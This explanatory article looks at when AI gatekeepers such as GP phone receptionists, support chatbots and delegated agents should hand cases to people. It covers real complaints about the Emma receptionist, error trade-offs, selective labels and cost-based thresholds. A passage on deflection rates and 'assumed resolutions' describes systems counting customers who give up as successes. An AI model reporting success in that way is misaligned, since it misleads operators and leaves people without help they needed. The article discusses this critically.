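# When AI at the front line should hand over to a person: escalation and handoff policies

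## What is an AI gatekeeper, and what does an escalation policy decide?

An AI gatekeeper is an automated system that is the first point of contact for a service. It either handles a case itself or passes it to a more capable or more authorised handler, usually a person. Such systems now answer the phone at doctors' surgeries, open customer service chats, screen posts on online platforms and carry out work that people delegate to them. In each setting, the system determines which cases reach a person. The rule for this choice is called an escalation policy, and many organisations have one without having written it down.

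A call to a family doctor shows the choices involved. Some GP surgeries in South Yorkshire, in northern England, have an AI receptionist that patients often know as Emma. According to *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, the system answers every call at once and asks why the patient is ringing. The patient replies in ordinary speech. The system then asks some questions, usually including name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next. If the problem is medical, a GP makes the clinical decision.

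The system doesn't diagnose anyone, but at every point in the call one of four things can happen next. The system can handle the request itself, for instance by sending the caller a link, ask another question, or hand the caller to a receptionist. The call can also end, either because the system has directed the caller elsewhere or because the caller gives up.

Small settings determine much of how a call is handled. When the system fails to recognise a word, it may ask the caller to spell it, sometimes in the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). This helps prevent misheard medicine names, but it is hardest for people with strong local accents or names uncommon in English. A caller may have to ask for a person more than once, and someone at the surgery sets how many times. The surgery can also choose phrases, such as a request for reception, that trigger an immediate transfer. Suppliers told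 Healthwatch Doncaster that callers without a smartphone or internet access would not automatically reach a person, although a surgery can arrange for them to do so.

One patient needed to see someone that day, but the app offered an appointment a week away, so she rang the surgery. The system kept repeating itself and could not make out what she said. She was in serious pain and ended up in tears. She explained her symptoms, was told to go to A&E (the hospital emergency department), and hung up, and the surgery counts that call as answered in its figures.

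A&E may have been the right place for her, but Healthwatch Doncaster does not report what was wrong or whether she went. It also warns that people tend to contact it when something has gone wrong, and many patients, especially younger ones, told it they prefer the new system. QuantumLoopAI, the developer of Emma, gives a more positive account in The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. According to the company, callers are free to request a human whenever they like, and over nine in ten patients say things have improved. The first claim is compatible with the complaints, because a caller who is free to ask at any time may still have to ask three times.

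### The parts of a policy

Escalation is the decision to pass a case to a person or a higher level. The handoff is the transfer itself, including whatever information goes with the case. Health care defines a handoff more strictly. AHRQ PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*, a page on a US patient safety site, quotes the definition as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication". By that definition, a request that sits unread in a surgery's inbox has been escalated but not yet handed off, because nobody has accepted the case.

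An escalation policy specifies which cases the AI hands over, when, to whom and with what information. It also has to cover what happens if nobody responds.

Some **triggers** for escalation need no judgement from the system. Surgeries can keep a bypass list of phone numbers that always ring through to a person, and a keyword works in much the same way. Other triggers depend on the system detecting its own limits. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for work that people and AI agents share, has an agent abstain and escalate for reasons such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or reaching the edge of its authority. A system that is wrong but confident never sets off this second kind of trigger.

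An escalation policy decides whether a system hands over at once or tries first. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2025) treats a customer's request as a series of attempts. After each failure, the human agent either continues or transfers the customer to an expert. Waiting to transfer saves the expert time but takes more of the customer's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a further reason for AI agents doing delegated work to ask early: the person can answer while the agent works on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

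An escalation policy decides who receives the case, which may be a receptionist, a specialist, the person who assigned the job, or another machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a health system in which one agent escalates to a second, "caregiver" agent, which can then escalate to a human clinician. Staffing can also change the rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant booking company whose customer service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. Under such a rule, a request that would normally reach a person could stay with the machine when fewer people are on duty.

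An escalation policy decides what information to pass on. In a warm transfer the next person gets the context, while in a cold transfer the customer has to start again. Customers surveyed by Dada and colleagues preferred warm transfers even when they meant a longer wait, but the same paper notes that chatbots typically cannot provide them. Hospitals have worked on the content of handoffs for longer. *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, lists what the receiver should get, including the severity of the illness, a summary of events so far, a to-do list, contingency plans, medicines and allergies. It also cites the I-PASS programme, which nine medical centres introduced in a study covering 10,740 admissions. Preventable adverse events fell by 30%, but I-PASS combines several measures, so the fall cannot be credited to the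 checklist alone. For software agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a similar list: the original goal word for word, progress and failed attempts, the reason for escalating, a saved state to resume from, and next steps labelled as suggestions.

An escalation policy also decides what happens if nobody picks up. One option is to proceed on a default. *CHAP* describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague to choose from set options, and proceeds on a default if no reply comes within the time allowed. That is tolerable for an order that someone can reinstate, but it would be a poor rule for chest pain. Another option is to put the case in a queue, but cases can get lost there. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, concerns patients who "drop off"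 the worklists in the NHS electronic referral service. No AI is involved in that example; the referral exists, but the patient may vanish from the list that staff work through. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) tells surgeries to settle in advance what happens if the AI receptionist fails, and to keep other routes open for patients who struggle with it.

An escalation policy exists even where nobody has thought about it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate. Similarly, many of the things patients complained about at the South Yorkshire surgeries were default settings that nobody had changed.

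### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper can keep a case that it should have passed on, or pass on a case that it could have dealt with.

| | The case needed a person | The case did not need a person |
|---|---|---|
| **System handed over** | Correct escalation | Unneeded escalation (in medicine, over-triage) |
| **System kept the case** | Missed escalation (in medicine, under-triage) | Correctly kept |

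Suppose 1,000 people ring a surgery in a week and 50 of them need a clinician that day. The system passes on 200 callers, including 45 of the 50, so it misses 5 escalations and makes 155 unneeded ones. Its sensitivity, the share of callers needing a clinician that it passes on, is 90%. Passing on all 1,000 would raise sensitivity to 100%, but staff would have to handle every call, as they did before. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the number of unneeded escalations.

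The threshold is the level of confidence or risk at which the system switches from acting to handing over. A system that acts only when it is at least 95% sure will hand over more often than one that acts at 80%, so it will usually miss fewer cases that need a person but make more unnecessary handoffs. The right threshold depends on how much harm each of these errors does.

It also depends on calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. A well-calibrated system is right in about 95% of the cases where its stated confidence is 95%. An average can hide bad calibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested language models on recorded human decisions and inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, this confidence averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But within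 particular groups of cases, it ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. The model would escalate unnecessarily in the first group and act on mistakes it should have referred in the second.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. In *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2021) studied over 300,000 visits to a hospital emergency department, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. About 10% of patients went through a second stage, a clinical decision unit, before that decision. They estimate that without the unit, unnecessary admissions would have been 14.3% higher and wrongful discharges 29.6% higher. Choosing the right patients for the unit also mattered, since sending patients there at random would have cut its benefit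 by more than half.

### Gatekeepers before AI

Most of the thinking about escalation comes from studies of people, including doctors who act as gatekeepers. *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems?*, a literature review, describes the general practitioner's role as authorising access to specialists, hospital care and diagnostic tests. *Striving towards integrated people-centred health services*, an article on the Australian system, traces that role to an 1858 compromise in the UK that joined three streams of medical practice in one profession. It also describes the GP as a broker who helps patients find their way through the specialist system. An AI receptionist that can only pass on a message or refuse to do so controls access but doesn't help people find their way as a broker does.

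*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) brought the idea into operations research, the mathematical study of how to run services. In its model, a gatekeeper makes an initial diagnosis, then either refers the customer to a specialist or tries to solve the problem, with less chance of success on harder problems. The paper derives the firm's best referral rate from the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist. The gatekeeper knows how hard each case is and how good they are at solving it, but the firm does not, and bonuses that depend only on referral rates do not always produce the best result. This matters for companies that judge a chatbot by its deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person, because that rate rises both when the bot solves a problem and when the customer gives up.

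Human gatekeepers change how often they refer cases depending on how busy they are, although early models assumed a constant rate. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) examined 16,355 births over five years in a UK maternity unit, where midwives attend the birth and decide with the mother whether to call in a physician. When the unit was very busy (1.90 patients per midwife) rather than very quiet (0.39), mothers with complex needs were 14.2% more likely to be referred for a physician-led delivery, while mothers with simpler needs were 28.8% less likely to get an epidural.

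A chatbot does not get tired in this way and can take an almost unlimited number of enquiries at once, so the shortage moves to the people behind it. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models this arrangement. Every request the chatbot fails to resolve joins a queue for a human agent, who can serve only one queue at a time. Spending less on the chatbot therefore lengthens the wait for everyone who needs the human agent.

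### Four settings

In health care, patients describe their symptoms to the gatekeeper, which can escalate to a receptionist, nurse, GP or emergency department. A missed escalation can leave an illness untreated, while an unneeded one takes an appointment from somebody else, which matters in a surgery where the same-day slots run out. At one practice in Healthwatch Doncaster's report, patients who could not use the phone system came to the door before eight and took the day's appointments while others were still answering the computer's questions.

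In customer service, the case is usually a complaint, a refund or a fault, and a service worker takes it over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that in August 2024 the AI at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, handled only standardised issues, which made up less than 10% of chats, and that each of these chats had a named human supervisor. Software escalated a chat when the problem was beyond the AI or the customer showed frustration, and supervisors could also step in on their own judgement. A missed escalation leaves the customer with an unsolved problem, and they may contact the company again or leave, while an unneeded escalation takes up a worker's time.

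In content moderation, by contrast, the person affected has often not contacted anyone. An automated system scores a post and then leaves it up, takes it down or sends it to a human reviewer. If the system wrongly handles a post without sending it to a reviewer, a threat can stay online or a legitimate post can disappear, and these harms fall on different people. Unneeded escalations delay urgent posts by filling the reviewers' queue with material the software could have cleared. Fraud screening divides the work similarly, as Montanari and colleagues note, with software clearing routine transactions and human analysts looking at the uncertain ones.

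Agents that do delegated work escalate decisions that arise within a task. Wang and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which two agents work for the same person. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If an agent guesses wrong, it may build a lot of work on the guess. But asking when the answer is already in the files interrupts the user unnecessarily and may delay the other agent's question, which only the user can answer.

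## How does a gatekeeping failure differ from a wrong answer?

A wrong answer usually leaves something for a person to check. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool in the UK's health service gave a patient a false diagnosis. A clinician must review the output of such tools before it enters the patient's record, but the medical practice appears to have let the errors through. Even so, the mistake stayed in the record, where somebody could find it later.

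When an AI fails to escalate, the person who would have checked its work never sees the case. If a phone system ends a call that it should have passed to reception, no receptionist gets a transcript to question. Only the caller can notice the mistake, and callers often ring because they don't know how serious their problem is.

Callers sometimes give a service a second chance. *Development and testing of the KERNset*, a paper on telephone triage at Dutch out-of-hours GP services, cites research in which 47% of patients who got advice by phone later made contact again. Those who had a better experience with the triage nurse were less likely to do so. Good advice may have solved their problem, or patients may be slower to question bad advice from someone pleasant.

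### Failing before there is an answer

A gatekeeper can also fail without giving any answer. Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did August 2026* (2026), a monthly digest from the patient watchdog in a South Yorkshire town, includes a resident's account of his or her wife's call to their GP. The wife speaks Urdu and no English, but the surgery's AI receptionist, Emma, did not change language, and the wife could not get through to a person. When the resident tried the system, it acknowledged that the caller spoke Urdu and found English difficult, which was all the information it needed to hand over. Instead, it replied that it could currently speak only English and did not transfer the call.

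Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says in Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) that Emma supports 17 languages besides English and transfers any call it cannot understand or deal with. Perhaps the surgery had never switched on the other languages. Healthwatch Doncaster lists language among the settings that surgeries control, and at one surgery it spoke to, nobody knew of anyone ever using the language function. The language setting could explain why Emma spoke only English, but not why it failed to transfer the call.

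Other complaints concern accents. Kym Gleeson, who manages Healthwatch Rotherham, said that Emma can't always tell what people with broad Yorkshire accents are asking for. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a patient who could never get the system to understand, hung up and didn't try to book. According to Healthwatch Doncaster, another patient called four times without getting her answers across. These are individual complaints, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

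The best-known case, reported by the BBC, involved a woman recovering from a stroke. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026), which draws on the BBC's report and an opinion piece by the head of a business phone company, states that she was 71 and tried five times to book an appointment. The Next Web adds that the stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could hold the handset with only one hand and needed the speakerphone, but the AI receptionist asked her not to use it. She moved to another practice, and the surgery has since withdrawn the system. She was not having a stroke when she rang, so the case is evidence about access to a GP, not about whether an AI receptionist can recognise an emergency. Corbeels notes that the reporting does not establish how often such failures occur.

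Poor speech recognition need not stop a caller from getting help. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones describes a West London surgery where Emma recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza". It also took down requests for medication without asking which medication. Both mistakes wasted staff time, but the requests still reached the surgery's inbox, where a receptionist could read them and ring the patient. Mishearing becomes a gatekeeping failure when the system keeps asking the same question until the caller gives up. A surgery could prevent much of this by transferring the call after a set number of failed attempts, which requires no medical judgement from the software.

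### Accuracy and unequal costs

The usual score for a system that answers questions is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy is a poor score for a gatekeeper because the cases that most need a person are often rare. Suppose 100,000 people contact a service and 500 of them have an emergency. The system passes 80% of the emergencies to a person, along with 5% of everyone else.

Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 contacts, of which 500 are emergencies. It hands 400 of the emergencies over to staff and misses 100. It also hands over 4,975 of the other 99,500 contacts (5%) unnecessarily, so only about 7% of the 5,375 cases staff receive are emergencies. The system makes the right choice for 94,925 contacts, an accuracy of 94.9%. A system that never handed anyone over would be 99.5% accurate, but it would miss all 500 emergencies.

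| Policy | Missed emergencies | Needless handoffs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over 80% of emergencies and 5% of the rest | 100 | 4,975 | 94.9% |
| Never hands over | 500 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Hands over everyone | 0 | 99,500 | 0.5% |

The ranking comes out this way because a missed emergency and a needless handoff lower accuracy equally. People who study telephone triage don't consider the two errors equally bad. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, a review of research, says that a safe and efficient service keeps under-triage to a minimum and over-triage acceptably low.

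Compared with never handing over, the system in this example catches 400 emergencies but makes 4,975 needless handoffs, or about 12 for each emergency caught. It is therefore the better policy if missing an emergency is more than about 12 times as bad as taking up a staff member's time needlessly. Missing a possible heart attack easily meets that threshold, but missing a late parcel may not. Handing over everyone would catch the last 100 emergencies but add 94,525 needless handoffs, or about 945 for each additional emergency caught.

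The 4,975 needless handoffs would still take staff about 415 hours at five minutes each, which is how long calls took during the morning rush at the London surgery. They can also harm the people the policy is meant to protect, since the 400 real emergencies wait in the same queue unless staff can pick them out. The share of real emergencies in the queue depends partly on how common they are among all contacts. If 5,000 of the 100,000 contacts were emergencies, 46% of the cases in the same system's queue would be real.

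### The outcomes that nobody records

A surgery running this system could not fill in the table. Its staff would find 400 emergencies among the 5,375 handoffs, but they would not see the 100 missed among the 94,625 contacts the system closed. The handoffs could look exactly the same if the system had missed 1,000. The surgery can therefore work out how many of its handoffs were needed, but not what share of emergencies the system caught.

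Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of bail, taken from work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. An example closer to a surgery's phone line is the child maltreatment hotline in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), where the outcome is known only if a screener takes the case further. The problem is also known in medical diagnosis, hiring and content moderation, according to the survey of earlier work in *From Biased Selective Labels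 to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as a short equation:

Y = Z × Y*

For a gatekeeper, Y* is the truth about a case (1 for an emergency, 0 otherwise), Z is 1 if the case reached someone who could find out and 0 if it did not, and Y is the value recorded. For a missed emergency, Y* is 1 and Z is 0, so Y is 0, just as it would be for a call about opening hours. Without Z, an analyst will read this 0 as "no emergency" when it means "unknown".

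Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from the ones they have, but this requires two assumptions. One is that, among cases that look alike in the data, the chance of seeing the outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome is. Judges can violate it because they notice things in court that aren't in the data. An automated gatekeeper may do better, since its operator can store everything that went into its decision. Callers who hang up are still a problem, because how ill they feel may affect whether they stay on the line and may not be in the data.

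The other assumption is that every kind of case has some chance of reaching a person. A fixed threshold violates it, because no case below the threshold reaches one. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything that influenced the decision.

Researchers can sometimes recover outcomes that the call handlers never saw. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, examined 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent care phone line, and checked whether the patients went to an emergency department or entered hospital within 24 hours. But the sample included only calls that were assessed first by someone without clinical training and then again in an assessment led by a clinician. About half of patients never reach the second assessment, so the study cannot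 show how many emergencies the first handlers missed among the calls they closed themselves.

Researchers can also write test cases with known answers, as they did for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, but those cases cannot measure how many real callers a service has missed. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of the contacts the system closed. In the example above, only about one closed contact in 946 was an emergency, so a check of 1,000 would find about one on average.

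### Counting people who give up as successes

The deflection rate counts some of these failures as successes. Suppose a company's chatbot takes 1,000 contacts. It solves 600 problems and passes 200 customers to staff, and the other 200 give up. The deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person, is 80%. The company then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 100 of the customers who would have used it give up instead. The deflection rate rises to 90%, although the chatbot still solves only 600 problems.

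Intercom, a customer service software company, charges clients for conversations that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the latter an "assumed resolution". Many customers leave because they have what they need, but conversations that customers silently give up on are also counted as resolved.

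Intercom removes the charge for a resolution if the customer reopens the conversation, according to a post on its user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). The poster was worried about customers who come back another way, such as by phone. Another user, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), asked Intercom to report how many customers start a new conversation within a set time, and pointed out that even a customer who confirms a resolution may later find that the answer didn't work.

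Zendesk, which sells similar software, is stricter. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, an automated resolution requires 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the answer was relevant. This should filter out some failures, but a relevant answer can still leave the problem unsolved.

Similar figures appear in advertising for AI receptionists. In Think Digital Partners' *RoboReception eyes GP market after successful rollout in UK dental surgeries* (2025), a co-founder of RoboReception says its system handled more than 70,000 calls with "zero missed calls" and resolved 96% of enquiries without a person. Software that picks up every call misses none, however the conversations go. The 96% is more informative if the company checked that callers got what they wanted, and much less so if it counted everyone who didn't reach a person. The dental clinics also got 500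 new patient bookings in about six months, which is better evidence that the system helped at least some callers.

Ordinary phone menus have the same problem. NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony in General Practice* explains that official statistics class a call as "dealt with" if it ends during the automated menu, before the caller joins the queue. Some of these callers pressed a button that diverted them to another service, while others listened to a message and hung up. In August 2026, 25.3% of calls to GP surgeries, or nearly 7 million, ended this way, according to NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, August 2026* (2026). The figures don't show how many of those callers got what they needed.

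### The service that the AI replaced

Some people who give up on an AI receptionist would have given up on the old phone queue too. Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did July 2026* (2026) includes a complaint from someone whose elderly mother doesn't know how to use her surgery's AI receptionist, and another from a patient who often has to ring a different surgery from 8am for several days in a row to get through to anyone.

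National figures show how large the older problem is. Of the 27.2 million calls in NHS England's August 2026 data, staff answered 57.7%, and 10.4% (2.8 million) ended while the caller was queuing. Those 2.8 million calls came from fewer people, because each repeat call is counted separately. The measures do not record whether a surgery uses an AI receptionist, so the data cannot show whether AI makes the problem better or worse.

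Human receptionists can also shut out the groups that struggle with Emma. Stamma (2024), a British charity for people who stammer, describes callers who get through and then "block", which means they try to speak but no sound comes out. Staff under pressure often assume a bad line and hang up, which sends the caller to the back of the queue. In Healthwatch Rotherham's *Barriers to accessing Primary Care Services for Rotherham residents*, people whose first language isn't English describe feeling rushed, and Healthwatch warns that some may be unable to book an appointment.

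Callers who do reach a person don't always get the right level of care. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, simulated patients rang 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, and staff weren't told which calls were tests. Staff chose the right level of care in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. The cases were of low or moderate urgency, and triage staff do better with very urgent ones. The KERNset paper reports that, across other studies, an average of about 10% of triage calls were potentially unsafe, rising to 50% in tests with high-risk simulated patients. Emma doesn't assess urgency, so these figures are a benchmark for AI systems that do.

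There is some evidence that automation shortens queues. Lingwell Croft, a surgery in West Yorkshire, introduced online request forms and an automated telephone assistant. West Yorkshire Health and Care Partnership's *Lingwell Croft Surgery introduce new total digital triage system* says two or three patients now wait for a receptionist at any one time, down from around 30. Much of the improvement may have come from the online forms, and the queue would also look shorter if some callers gave up before joining it. In Rotherham, Gleeson accepts that Emma has sped up call handling overall.

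At first, Emma ended the London surgery's 8am rush, when 25 people would ring at once. But patients then learned how to force a transfer to a receptionist, and the queues came back. The surgery has decided to stop using Emma.

Surgeries also have other ways to shorten the queue. Abbey Medical Centre in Warwickshire used data from its digital phone system to schedule more receptionists at busy times, and abandoned calls fell from 247 to 17 a day, according to HTN's *92 percent of GP practices in England have cloud-based telephony in place* (2024). One practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that she could employ someone full-time for what the AI receptionist costs, and would prefer to. But hiring is not always possible. The London surgery had lost five of the six receptionists it had recruited since the previous July.

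Across the North East and Yorkshire, the share of people who found it easy to contact their GP rose from 62% in July 2024 to 72.9% in 2025, according to NHS England's *More than 240 GPs join NHS in North East and Yorkshire* (2025). Access at a surgery that brought in an AI receptionist during that period might therefore have improved somewhat without it. A fair test would compare similar surgeries with and without the system and count the people who needed care but never got through, which none of the evidence above does.

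An AI receptionist and a phone queue might turn away different people, even if they turned away the same number. A queue mostly turns away callers who run out of time or patience, and they may get through another day. Software that cannot understand someone's speech is likely to fail that person every time, as it failed the woman recovering from a stroke on five attempts. Language barriers with human staff can be just as persistent, but someone who stammers may reach a more patient receptionist on the next call.

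Surgeries can protect these callers by putting their numbers on the bypass list. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that it is one of their most valuable tools. Hardly any patients know the list exists, and some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form.

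## When should the system hand over, in theory?

The simplest version of the choice needs only three numbers: the chance that the system is right, the cost of a wrong action and the cost of a person's time. Suppose a chatbot is about to grant or refuse a refund, and its answer is right with probability p. If a wrong action costs w, acting costs (1 − p) × w on average. Handing over costs l, the price of a person's time, provided that the person always gets the case right. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × w is less than l, which rearranges to:

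p > 1 − l/w

With w = 50 and l = 5, the threshold is 0.9. A chatbot's expected loss from acting is 2.50 at 95% confidence and 10 at 80%, compared with 5 from asking.

C. K. Chow derived this rule in work on machines that recognise printed characters, and researchers still call handing over the "reject option". The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 500 and 50 give the same threshold as costs of 50 and 5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a handover cost that varies from case to case, so the threshold varies too. If a person's time costs 15 at night instead of 5, the threshold at night falls to 0.7.

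People make mistakes too. If the person gets 4% of cases wrong, handing over costs 5 for their time plus 4% of 50, which is 7 in all. The threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.86. In general, the system should act when:

p > h − l/w

Here h is the person's chance of being right. The 4% should describe the cases the person will receive, which may be harder than average. If staff get 15% of those cases wrong, the threshold is 0.75.

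The person may also be much better at some kinds of case than at others. Suppose the system is 88% sure about two cases of different kinds. The person gets 99% of the first kind right, so the threshold is 0.89 and the system should hand over. The person gets only 80% of the second kind right, so the threshold is 0.70 and the system should act. No rule based on the system's confidence alone could make both choices correctly, because that confidence is the same in both cases. Learning to defer therefore trains a model to compare its own chances of being right with a person's on each kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) present ways to train such models.

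### A rare danger needs its own threshold

In Chow's rule, every wrong action costs the same. For a surgery's phone line, it is easier to start from the chance that the caller is in danger. Call this chance p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M. Keeping the call costs p × M on average, and handing it over costs (1 − p) × F. The system should hand over when:

p > F/(F + M)

With F = 10 and M = 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, so the system should keep a call only if the estimated chance of danger is below about 1%.

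Using one confidence threshold for all cases is therefore a mistake. Suppose a caller asks for a repeat prescription and mentions a tight chest. The system is 97% sure that this is a routine request, which passes the 0.9 threshold from the refund example. But if the other 3% is the chance of a heart problem, the expected loss is 30 if the system keeps the call and 9.70 if it hands the call over. The system needs a separate estimate of the danger, with its own threshold.

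These costs imply that a surgery should accept up to 100 unneeded handoffs to catch one more emergency. In the earlier example of 100,000 contacts, the system made about 12 unneeded handoffs per emergency, well within that limit. Handing over everyone would have added 945 for each extra emergency caught, which is far too many.

The formula assumes that handing over a real emergency does no harm, although the patient may lose time while waiting for a person. The system may also have a third option, such as telling the caller to ring for an ambulance immediately. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this case, with two thresholds instead of one. Suppose the delay carries a penalty of 100 when the danger is real, and an unnecessary ambulance carries a penalty of 300. The system should then handle calls with a risk below about 1.1% itself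 and hand over those between 1.1% and 74%. Above 74%, it should tell the caller to ring for an ambulance, because the expected harm from waiting for a receptionist outweighs the risk of sending an ambulance unnecessarily.

### When the person is busy

So far, we have given a person's time a fixed value, but in practice each handoff also makes other people wait. Suppose one person can clear 10 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the simplest queue model, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is one hour divided by the gap between hourly capacity and hourly arrivals.

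| Handoffs per hour | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 minutes | 0.7 |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |

Going from 8 handoffs an hour to 9 doubles the average time a case spends in the system, from 30 minutes to 60. The extra case spends an hour there and adds half an hour to each of the other eight, so it adds five hours to people's total time in the system. Going from 4 to 5 adds only about 20 minutes to that total.

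The right threshold therefore falls as the queue grows. In the refund chatbot example, a wrong action costs 50 and the worker's time costs 5. If each hour a customer spends in the system also costs 2, one more handoff costs about 5.70 when the worker is handling 4 cases an hour, and the threshold is 0.89. At 8 cases an hour, one more handoff costs 15 and the threshold falls to 0.70. The chatbot should therefore give some answers itself at busy times that it would hand over at quiet times.

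Raising the threshold at busy times is uncomfortable when cases may be dangerous. The same five hours of waiting would double the harm from a false alarm from 10 to 20 and raise the risk threshold from 1% to about 2%. A caller with a 1.5% chance of an emergency would then reach a person on a quiet morning but not on a busy one. A surgery can avoid much of this problem by adding staff at busy times, or by having staff take the riskiest calls first so that low-risk handoffs don't delay urgent ones.

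*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a review centre where each escalated task has a fixed review cost, plus a delay cost that can grow faster than the queue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, notes that escalation rules and staffing have to be set together. If cases arrive at least as fast as staff can clear them, the expected wait grows without limit. Even a shorter wait is too long if the person answers too late to undo the action. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as refused if no one is available in time. That works when an agent needs permission to delete files, but refusing a patient who needs a doctor doesn't make the patient any safer.

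*Local or Escalate?* (2026) measures the trade-off between accuracy and waiting in a voice assistant, although the assistant escalates to a stronger AI model and not to a person. On 240 test questions, the assistant was right 42.1% of the time when it answered everything itself and 79.6% when it escalated everything. Escalating half the questions gave 69.2% accuracy and an average wait of 5.95 seconds, down from 8.68 seconds when it escalated everything. Escalating a random half would have given about 61%, so around 70% of the improvement over answering everything itself came from escalating more questions, and the rest came from choosing which ones.

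### Gatekeepers that can try first

Chow's rule treats a wrong action as final. But customers can often tell when an attempt has failed, such as when a chatbot's instructions don't fix the Wi-Fi, and can then go to someone else.

It can make sense for the system to try first even when it will probably fail. Suppose an attempt costs 1, a specialist costs 10, and a failed attempt adds 5 for annoyance and delay before the customer reaches the specialist. If the attempt succeeds with probability f, trying costs 1 + (1 − f) × 15 on average, while referring at once costs 10. Trying has the lower average cost when f is above 0.4. This threshold is far lower than the 0.9 in the refund example because the specialist corrects the failure. It would be wrong to use it where failures can go unnoticed, as with a missed heart attack, which may look like a successful call until the patient collapses.

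A human gatekeeper also needs an incentive to follow the best rule. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus for referral rates may not be enough, and that the firm may also need to pay for customer volume. When gatekeepers differ in ability, the firm can offer two contracts, each designed to attract one type, or find a single contract that leads both types to make the right decisions.

Real workers do respond to such incentives. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a call centre at a US bank where agents transferred anywhere from 3.8% to 36.9% of calls about access to online banking. The bank introduced a scorecard, linked to bonuses and shifts, that discouraged agents from transferring quick problems and encouraged them to transfer long ones. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. There was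 no comparison group, and a lower transfer rate isn't necessarily better.

Hathaway and colleagues then ran experiments in which participants chose between another attempt and a transfer. When transfers carried a financial penalty, participants cut them by more than the penalty justified. They did not overreact to a queue in the same way. A manager who fines staff for transferring may therefore cause more missed escalations than the size of the fine would suggest.

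The software's supplier may have a financial incentive to avoid handing over. Intercom, for example, charges for each resolved conversation, which gives it a reason to count conversations as resolved. *Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012) studies firms that pay a vendor to do the gatekeeping, and includes the "mistreatment" cost of the gatekeeper's failed attempts along with staffing and waiting costs. A contract that pays only for resolutions gives the vendor little reason to avoid mistreatment, unless failures reduce its pay.

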